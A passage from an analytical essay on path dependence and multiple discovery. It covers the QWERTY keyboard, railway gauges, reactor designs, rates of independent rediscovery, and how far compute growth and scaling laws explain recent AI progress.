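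Liebowitz and Margolis found contrary evidence in old newspapers. In a New York contest a few days later, McGurrin typed 95.8 words a minute, barely ahead of May Orr at 95.2. Early in 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph in Brooklyn, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. If several people on several machines were this fast, it is very unlikely that one contest decided which keyboard became standard.

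Puffert, who had worked as David's research assistant, replies that David's explanation never depended on the contest. In David's view, the contest mainly helped to show that touch typing worked, and schools and manuals then taught it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis did not address this mechanism directly. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts and supplied those typists to offices along with the machines, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Puffert thinks the early history depended on how much of the teaching came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools, but nobody in the dispute has counted how much each provided.

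### A good solution to a problem that went away

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, asked how well QWERTY had done the job Sholes designed it for. The 44 typebars of the early Remington hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. According to a traditional story, Sholes took a list of the most common letter pairs in English and moved the letters in each pair apart.

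Kay shows that such a list would have been little use. Any typebar has two neighbours among the other 43, so the chance that a random arrangement puts two given letters side by side is only 2/43. If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance that it separates all of the twelve commonest pairs is

(1 − 2/43)^12 ≈ 0.56

Kay prints 0.52, apparently a slip, but either figure means that luck alone would probably have done the job.

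The harder problem was that the ring had only 18 numbers and punctuation marks to place between 26 letters, so some letters had to be neighbours. Sholes's layout puts together letters that rarely meet in English words, such as F and V, or X and D. Kay tested it by searching *Life on the Mississippi*, Mark Twain's book of about 145,000 words, for pairs of letters whose typebars were neighbours. In Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he repeated the search with Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and a later Remington. The table gives the number of times that a typist would have struck neighbouring typebars one after the other:

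| Layout | *Life on the Mississippi* | *A Tale of Two Cities* |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

The Dvorak figure for Twain comes from Galbraith and Kay. On Sholes's machine, Dvorak's layout would have risked a jam about 16 times as often as QWERTY did. The figures count risky pairs, not actual jams, and Dvorak designed his layout for much later machines. Still, the counts make it hard to believe that QWERTY was arbitrary or that anyone chose it to slow typists down.

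Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 papers from Densmore's collection, including letters, accounts and patent applications, and found only a few minor remarks about keyboard design. They take this as a sign that the partners were guarding a trade secret. But the partners may also have thought the layout didn't matter much. In his letter complaining about having to unlearn, Densmore wrote that the change made "but little or no difference", though he thought it better for all machines to be alike.

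Sholes could also have solved the jamming problem with a slightly different keyboard. Galbraith and Kay found, for example, that he could have swapped V and J without creating any common pairs. So the problem explains the general kind of layout, but not the position of every letter.

### Why the layout stayed

Whether the QWERTY layout began by accident and whether it persists because of its history are separate questions. Sholes may have had an excellent reason for choosing it in 1873, and people today may still use it only because earlier people did.

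In 1897, soon after QWERTY became the standard, the Underwood company introduced a typewriter whose typebars struck the front of the paper, so that typists could see what they were writing. Underwood kept QWERTY but arranged the typebars differently, which undid Sholes's careful separation of letters. Kay reports that jamming then troubled typists for much of the twentieth century, and that Dvorak's layout would have caused less of it on these machines. IBM solved the problem only in the early 1960s, by replacing the typebars with a rotating ball. Kay attributes Underwood's decision to keep QWERTY to the lock-in that David and Arthur described.

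The Spanish keyboard supports the same conclusion. French, Italian and German typists got variants of QWERTY that suited their languages. In Italian, Z often stands next to A, as in *piazza*, so the Italian version moved Z away from A. The same pair is common in Spanish, but nobody made a Spanish version. In one nineteenth-century Spanish novel, Kay counted 1,330 risky pairs from the part of the QWERTY ring around Z, and only one with the Italian arrangement. He tentatively suggests that Spain was too small a market to justify its own version and that American exporters brought QWERTY with them.

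Kay's view of QWERTY has changed. In 2011 he called it "a highly path-dependent outcome" and took his results as support for David and Arthur. His later paper on the European versions still accepted lock-in but found no sign of a harmful mistake. By 2025, Galbraith and Kay denied that QWERTY's survival was a case of path dependence.

Galbraith and Kay offer two main reasons, and neither is very convincing. One is that computer users can now change their layout with free software and hardly ever do. But software changes only the keyboard, and the obstacle David emphasised is that typists have memorised the old layout. The other is that QWERTY suits modern typing because it often makes the hands alternate, which is faster than using one hand twice. Galbraith and Kay base this on ten common letter pairs and five common groups of three letters, and QWERTY's lead over Dvorak comes mainly from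 the five groups. Of the ten most common pairs in a list that Kay used in 2011, Dvorak alternates hands for seven and QWERTY for five.

Kay also claims that QWERTY would win every time if history were rerun. He has shown that it would beat Dvorak on a Remington of the 1870s. But Dvorak's layout didn't exist then, and QWERTY's real rivals included machines without typebars. If the early typing schools had taught on one of those, Sholes's solution to jamming might not have helped him much.

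QWERTY was probably a sensible design that outlived its purpose because people had learned it. The layout was locked in, but that did not keep its first backers in control of the industry. Sholes sold his rights for a fixed sum, and Underwood, which took its keyboard from Remington's machines, set the pattern for the twentieth-century typewriter.

### Railway gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is stronger evidence that a small event can have a lasting effect. More than half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. That railway opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America.

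Puffert points out that a rival team competing for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. If that team had won, or if Stephenson had gained his experience at almost any other mine, the world's railways would probably have a different standard. Most engineers have favoured a broader gauge, so engineering merit does not explain the result.

The mechanism is also easier to observe in railways than in typing. A train can't run onto track of another gauge without special arrangements, so a new railway nearly always copied the gauge of the lines it connected to. When a company replaced track or wheels, the new ones had to fit the equipment still in use, so the gauge has outlasted the equipment that the first railways built for it.

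Railways offer a rough version of the comparison that Salganik and colleagues made between separate music markets. Different regions began with different gauges, and each tended to keep its own. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. The regions were not independent trials, because engineers everywhere followed the same fashions, first for broad gauges and later for narrow ones. Within those fashions, though, a new region's gauge often depended on who happened to be in charge. Regions that later settled on one gauge all chose one of the earliest.

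Some railways escaped lock-in. North American companies standardised their gauges fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Spain, however, has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert blames such costs mainly on a lack of foresight. Many early builders were planning local lines and did not imagine that their tracks would meet.

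Britain's small coal wagons show that a costly lock-in can persist even after everyone can see the cost. According to research that Puffert cites, larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But coal mines owned many of the wagons, the law protected their rights, and a railway would save little until it had replaced most of the fleet. This divided ownership kept the small wagons in use until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

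### Light-water reactors

In nuclear power, governments made the early choice. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design owed its lead to Cold War circumstances. In Puffert's summary of the study, engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors, and officials rushed it into civilian use because they cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. Each new plant then gave engineers more experience with light water, which made it the rational choice for the next plant.

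Cowan thought there were good scientific reasons to believe that other reactor designs might have been better if they had been developed as much. Nobody can check this directly, because those designs, like technology B in Arthur's second table, never were.

The reactor case is better evidence of lock-in than of chance. Different officials might well have made the same choice, because a submarine reactor was already available and the political pressure for quick results did not come from a single person. The choice of Stephenson's gauge seems to have depended more on chance, because a rival with a different gauge was competing for the same contract.

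### Designs and capabilities

All three cases concern the form of a technology, and none shows that the capability itself depended on a small event. By David's count, Sholes was the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter, and Thomas Edison patented an electric printing wheel in 1872, before Remington had made any machines for Sholes. If Stephenson had lost his contract, trains would still have run from Liverpool to Manchester, but on wider track. Cowan argues that the world may have built the wrong reactors, but he doesn't claim that it nearly missed nuclear power. The rush to build them may have brought civilian reactors forward, but his argument doesn't depend on whether it did.

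Economists picked these cases because they looked like lock-in, so we can't use them to estimate how common lock-in is. David called his own story illustrative. For AI, the cases suggest looking for lock-in where many people must use compatible technology, such as chips and software. We need a different kind of evidence to judge whether someone else would have produced systems with the same abilities, and how soon.

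## How often someone else would have made the same discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would probably have started using telephones at about the same time, but with Gray's design.

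When several groups are working on the same invention, chance has less effect on whether it gets made, because only one group has to succeed. Suppose five groups are working on a problem, and each has an even chance of solving it within five years. The chance that all five fail is 1/32, or about 3%. If one group loses its funding, the chance that the other four fail is 1/16, or about 6%, so the problem will still very likely be solved in that time. This assumes that the groups fail for unrelated reasons. If they all need a material that nobody can make yet, extra groups don't help.

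When a rival is close to the same invention, losing the first inventor would change who controls it much more than when it arrives. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's telephone and fought Bell's company over them until 1879, when Bell's side won. The winner can also affect how the technology develops afterwards. Lemley (2011) argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits held back better aeroplanes for over a decade. He also thinks James Watt's patents pushed other engineers towards a different design of steam engine, which turned out to be the practical one.

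### Lists without a denominator

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries in "Are inventions inevitable?", including the calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases in 1961, and that the psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. Merton (1963) observed that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times, by people as different as lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

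Merton concluded that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that a discovery only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. Barnett and colleagues similarly use multiple discovery to argue that the future of AI is largely fixed.

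Merton's claim is hard to test because people usually stop looking for something once it has been discovered. If only one person ever found something, Merton could reply that others would have found it had they not read about it first. That may well be true, but it means no number of single discoveries could count against his claim.

Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, used the lists to challenge patent law. In theory, a patent rewards an inventor for something that others in the field could not easily have produced. If almost every important invention comes from two or more teams working independently at about the same time, very few inventions deserve a patent. Lemley adds that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers.

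These lists can't show that single discoveries are rare, because their compilers left single discoveries out. Simonton's 1,434 cases span more than six centuries. They would be most of the discoveries made in that time if the total was 2,000, but a tiny fraction if it was ten million. Lemley also goes through the histories of famous inventions one by one and finds rivals for nearly all of them, which is better evidence, but only about famous inventions.

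### Attempts at a rate

Measuring how often discoveries are duplicated requires starting with all the discoveries in a field and counting how many had more than one discoverer. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several attempts to do this.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of those who responded, 63% said someone else had published their result first at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes the projects were on average half finished, and doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project. The career figure is much higher because a career contains many projects. At 2.5% each, a scientist with forty projects has a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

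Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, a team normally deposits it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein used these deposits to see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Their figure deserves more weight than Hagstrom's because the database covers almost the whole field and doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

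The rate is much lower for patents. Until 2013, the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period, which gives a rate of about 0.02%.

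The patent figure probably misses many rediscoveries. Journals sometimes print two similar papers side by side so that both teams get credit, but technological invention has no such arrangement, according to INSEAD Knowledge. An inventor who hears that a rival is ahead may therefore never apply for a patent. Clancy also tried a broader measure, counting patents that examiners later cited when they rejected someone else's application for lack of novelty. He estimates that other inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions within a decade. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of the later applicants may have copied the earlier invention.

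### From a rate to a delay

None of these figures directly answers the question of how long the world would have waited if the first discoverer had given up. Clancy makes a rough estimate by assuming that a project takes a year and that the chance of someone else publishing the idea stays the same every year afterwards. If that chance is p, the probability that nobody has found the idea after t years is

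(1 − p)^t

If each one-year project has a 3% chance of finding the idea, the probability that it is still undiscovered after 20 successive projects is 0.97^20, or 54%. With a 2% chance, it is 67%. If each project takes two years, the probabilities after 20 years rise to 74% and 82%.

The average delay follows from the same assumption. Call it T. One year always passes, and with probability 1 − p the year ends without a discovery and the wait starts again. So T = 1 + (1 − p)·T, which gives

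T = 1/p

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years | Years until the odds of rediscovery are even | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 | 50 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 | 33 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | one in a million | 1 | 2 |

The average is longer than the time to even odds because a few ideas stay missing for a very long time.

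Going by the rates in science, a typical discovery would have come decades later if its discoverers had missed it. The long lists of multiple discoveries are consistent with this, because scientists publish millions of papers and even a rate of 2% produces tens of thousands of such cases.

Clancy warns that the yearly chance may not be constant. It could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge and the missing idea becomes more obvious, or fall if the field moves on to other questions. A rising chance matters because the formula treats a rival as starting from scratch each year. Gray had nearly finished his telephone, so without Bell the delay would have been much shorter than the rarity of such inventions suggests.

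### Ideas that look valuable in advance

Clancy's calculation also gives every idea the same chance of rediscovery, but researchers don't divide their attention equally. Hill and Stein tested how much this matters. They predicted how many citations the structure of each protein would attract, using only what scientists knew before they started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Many more teams worked on the proteins with high predicted citations. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

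The prediction doesn't rely on hindsight, so it rules out the possibility that a discovery became famous only because two teams made it. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery.

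As an illustration, Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody rediscovers it within 20 years. He concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust, but its finer details are not.

Potter's count of major inventions supports this. He selected about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline. For 105 of them (55%), he found more than one plausibly independent effort. For 72 (38%), at least two of the efforts succeeded or came close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rates did not change much over the period, and they were similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

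The 38% is the better guide to whether someone else could have made the same discovery. The larger figure includes people who only described a workable idea, such as the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who patented a kind of transistor in 1926 that he almost certainly could not have built. Potter also had to judge which efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, for example, but Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Such judgements can change a count a lot. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces one family of mathematical ideas through many fields and counts six to twelve independent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence.

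Potter's 38% and the 2.9% for proteins don't show that major inventions are thirteen times as likely to have a second inventor, because Potter set no time limit. A Catalan physician proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of the earlier attempts. These count as multiple inventions even though 28 years separate them, so a high share of multiples doesn't guarantee a short delay between inventors.

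In a later study, which (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter looked at delay more directly by using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when 166 inventions first became technically plausible. Of these, 107 (64%) appeared within 50 years of that date. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) calls this reassuring and gives the aeroplane as an example. Engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible by the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. That gap of about 15 years is short in the history of transport, but it is longer than the whole period from the first successful large neural networks of the early 2010s to today's AI systems.

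Clancy thinks the discoveries least likely to have been made by someone else are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of discoveries made independently by more than one person. He calls this weak evidence, because he did not separate these discoveries from those whose importance was clear beforehand. Even if he had, the list would still omit ideas so unpromising that nobody has pursued them yet, since they can't appear in a timeline of historic inventions.

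### Do breakthroughs come in multiples?

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim on a much larger scale by finding multiple discoveries automatically. They used a score called the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper:

D = (N_i − N_j)/(N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later researchers cite the new paper and have largely stopped citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that such a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. If several papers displace the same reference, they count as multiple discoveries.

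James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA superseded one by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, who had wrongly proposed a triple helix. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also rejected the triple helix that year. Similarly, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in a paper dated 1937 each reformulated results by the logician Kurt Gödel.

The researchers compared the highest-scoring 2% of journal articles, from a database of more than 40 million, with each article's most-cited reference. The article and its reference belonged to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% expected from random pairing. The researchers then selected 12,564 high-scoring papers with at least 100 citations and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference.

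The sizes of these groups did not fit the model that Li and colleagues attribute to Merton. That model uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event occurs when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing it. Under this model, if the average idea had one discoverer, 37% of ideas would have none, 37% would have one, 18% two, and 8% three or more. In Merton's list, Simonton's list and the protein database, Li and colleagues found that a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict.

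They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But a long tail seems to me to suggest that some breakthroughs were much more likely than others to be made by someone else anyway, because if a few ideas have many discoverers, others must have fewer than the average suggests. The paper's main text also doesn't include the number of the 12,564 papers that had a partner, which is needed to show that breakthroughs are usually made more than once.

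Papers that displace the same predecessor may not have made the same discovery. Gas lamps and light bulbs both displaced candles, but they are different inventions. Treating them as equivalent works for asking whether people would have had better light at night, but not for asking whether cities would have had electric lighting. The method therefore gives more evidence about whether a problem would have been solved than about the form of the solution.

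The 62% figure is inconclusive because it uses only 292 broad fields, such as molecular biology, and researchers mostly cite work in their own field anyway. A fairer comparison would be with ordinary papers and their most-cited references. Two discoveries that share a reference also may not be independent. Watson and Crick, for example, had seen Franklin's data before they published.

The index can also miss twins. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation between two such papers can sharply lower their scores. In 1974 two teams independently discovered the same subatomic particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other's papers. Later work that cited both papers therefore seemed to be citing a discovery and an earlier paper it had built on. One paper's score fell from 0.80 to −0.64, below the cut-off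 of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used.

Kim and colleagues developed another method, which identifies pairs of papers from the same year that later researchers use in nearly the same way. They checked 80 highly cited physics papers from these pairs by hand. In 34 cases, independent teams had made the same discovery. In another 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, which doesn't show that anyone else would have made it. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) applied a similar method to a leading AI conference and found that simultaneous discoveries were about a tenth as common as in physics, perhaps because AI researchers post early drafts online and then cite one another.

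The results of Li and colleagues are of limited use for AI because their database leaves out conference papers, which make up most of what AI researchers publish. They do give a score for the paper that introduced the transformer, but it is only 0.03.

### Communities cut off from each other

The ideal test would be to separate two groups of scientists for decades and then compare their discoveries. Wars have come close to doing this. The First World War delayed the delivery of enemy journals by more than a year and largely stopped international conferences. In a study that Clancy describes, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that the share of citations scientists gave to work from the other side fell by 85%.

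Iaria and colleagues measured how similar each paper's title was to the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, American titles resembled German and Austrian titles about as closely as they resembled other American ones. During the war, titles from the two sides became less alike each year. This stopped once the journals began to circulate again, but the difference did not fully disappear.

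Some of this drift may have come from the armies' different needs, and similar titles can describe different discoveries. Still, the study suggests that scientists often have the same ideas because they read the same papers. Bell's rivals would have carried on without him, but they might all have taken longer if an earlier paper they all relied on had never appeared.

The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose work Clancy also describes, found large differences between Soviet and American mathematics. Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold started a field called symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When Soviet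 mathematicians began to travel freely, he asked one of them and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

Clancy's lower rates would predict a gap of 20 years. But Diaconis's story is about one problem, and people naturally remember what only the other side had found, not what both sides had found. Borjas and Doran also found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not greatly change the total number of American papers or how often they were cited. The most important Soviet results may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy proposes taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart. This would be a much better test than the anecdotes or the totals.

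### When rediscovery is fast

The number of capable groups matters most when it is small. Suppose the group that made a discovery had failed, and each rival had a 3% chance per year of making it. With one rival, the average delay would be 33 years. With 19, their combined chance would be 1 − 0.97^19, or 44% a year, and the average delay would be about two years and three months. Doubling the number of rivals to 38 would shorten the delay by only ten months.

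Rivals are more likely to make the same discovery if they have the same tools and knowledge. Once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it for signals, motors and lamps. Lemley suggests that if batteries suddenly became cheaper, many inventors could build portable versions of existing devices at once. He adds that most inventions are small steps, and each is likely to come soon after the last. A larger community may also make the same discovery more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes an experiment in which people invented categories for unfamiliar things, and large groups independently arrived at very similar ones.

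Finally, the groups have to know that there is something worth finding. Rusting steel was an expensive and familiar problem, so several people were either looking for a solution or ready to recognise one. Lemley notes that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Nobody else was looking for these inventions, so even many able people with the same equipment might have taken decades to find them.

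## What growth in computing power explains about AI progress

Computing, which all AI researchers use, has become cheaper throughout the field's history. If progress depends mainly on cheaper computing, it hardly matters which researcher had which idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), made the best-known case for a similar view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

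Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, by a large margin. Most computer-chess researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

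Sutton's explanation is that research projects are short. Computing power seems fixed over the length of one project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computation gets so much cheaper that a method able to use the extra computation does better. If he is right, researchers who back the wrong approach waste their own time but don't change which methods the field ends up using.

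Sutton's essay is better evidence about the form of AI than about its timing. Cheap computation did not produce any of these successes by itself. In speech recognition, Sutton writes, "a means was found to put it to good use", but he doesn't estimate how long finding such a means usually takes. He also picked the examples himself, and some built-in knowledge survived even in those. The vision systems he praises use convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

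### Scaling laws

Sutton gave no formula for how much extra computation is worth. Researchers had begun to measure this, and in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential set of scaling laws for language models. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is low if the model gave a high probability to what came next. C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how large the avoidable loss is to begin with, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

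Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and used values of 1.9 for E and 0.093 for α. Suppose a model with those values starts with a loss of 3.9:

| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 3.90 | 2.0% |
| 10× | 1.61 | 3.51 | 3.0% |
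| 100× | 1.30 | 3.20 | 4.1% |
| 1,000× | 1.05 | 2.95 | 5.2% |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the remaining avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. Progress is therefore expensive, but its size is roughly predictable for anyone who can pay for the compute. The formula has no term for who trains the model, which is why people who think AI progress depends little on chance events or single decisions find it persuasive.

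However, the formula describes one design trained in one way, and the early advice on training was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team tested.

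The laws also cover less of AI development than they used to. They relate loss to the compute used in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024 developers have also made large gains from further training by trial and error, and from letting models work for longer before they answer. Loss is also not the same as ability, so we can't tell from a fall in loss from 3.2 to 2.95 whether a model can now write a working program.

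### Current rates of growth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, publishes estimates of the main trends. These come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated on 5 November:

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× a year since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× a year |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× a year since 2023 |
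| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 |

The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. In February 2026, Ho wrote for Epoch AI that his best guess was now a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023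 to 2025, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only about 1.6.

Gundlach and Ho disagree partly because they count different things. Gundlach holds the training data and the size of the model fixed. Ho includes later stages of training and better data, which he thinks accounts for most of the improvement. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 8-fold a year by Gundlach's estimate and 50-fold by Ho's. Although the growth in training compute is fairly well known, nobody knows even roughly what share of total progress it represents.

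### Where the curves bend

If single events changed the pace of AI, we might expect the trends to change direction when those events happened. Three obvious candidates are the neural network AlexNet winning a major image-recognition contest in 2012, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

The data on whether AlexNet changed the pace of AI progress in 2012 are poor. The Capabilities Index covers only models from 2023 onwards, and the best-known studies of algorithmic progress start in 2012, so neither can show a change in that year. But Epoch AI fits a separate trendline to the training compute of models from what it calls the deep learning era, which suggests that compute grew differently before neural networks became dominant.

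ChatGPT's release did not visibly change the pace of improvement in AI capability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the index. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, scores 126.5, so the record hardly moved for almost a year. The release's effect is visible in hardware instead. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of AI computing power grew about 6× a year in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, then slowed to 2.5×.

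The clearest change in the trend came with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among earlier models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming,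 where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on them by trial and error. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Faster growth in computing power doesn't seem to explain this bend. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But compute may have determined when reasoning training became worth using. Ho thinks it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as 2019's GPT-2, and that it became important around the scale of GPT-4. If so, nobody could have brought this bend forward to 2019 by having the idea earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers changed several things within a few months, so the bend can't be credited to one idea.

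Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Extending the trend since 2024 gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174. The model was roughly five months ahead of the trend, but its score was about at the upper edge of normal variation. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, so the new score may not be strictly comparable with the older trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, which makes it unlikely that the high score depended on something only Anthropic knew.

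### How erratic parts make a smooth total

Nobody can tell in advance which research projects will succeed, but their combined effect can be fairly predictable, partly because many independent contributions average out. Suppose 100 projects each have a 10% chance per year of finding an improvement that raises efficiency by 12%. If ten succeed, efficiency rises 3.11-fold. In about three years out of four, between 7 and 13 succeed, and the gain is between 2.2-fold and 4.4-fold. Cancelling one project lowers the expected number of successes from 10 to 9.9, and the corresponding gain from 3.11-fold to 3.07-fold.

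Another reason is that developers move money and effort to whatever works. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models, DeepSeek and Google had their own by January 2025, and Anthropic had one in February. A trend line drawn through the best model at each date also leaves out failures, because they don't improve on the previous best.

We can roughly estimate how much this protects the curve by removing one company from it. In the list that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 trend, OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records since September 2024. If we remove all of OpenAI's models, another company reaches each of those ten scores between six weeks and seven months later, with a median delay of about three and a half months. GPT-4's record was slower to be matched, taking eleven and a half months. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so the individual delays are rough, but the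 curve would clearly have kept much the same shape.

This calculation leaves the other companies' models unchanged, but those companies had seen what OpenAI's models could do and knew which methods were worth copying. Without OpenAI, they might have spent the same money on something else. A smooth curve shows that progress was steady, but progress could have been just as steady at a slower rate. Similarly, if a country's economy grows at 2% a year for decades, that doesn't show it could never have grown at 1% or 3%.

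### A few inventions whose value grows with scale

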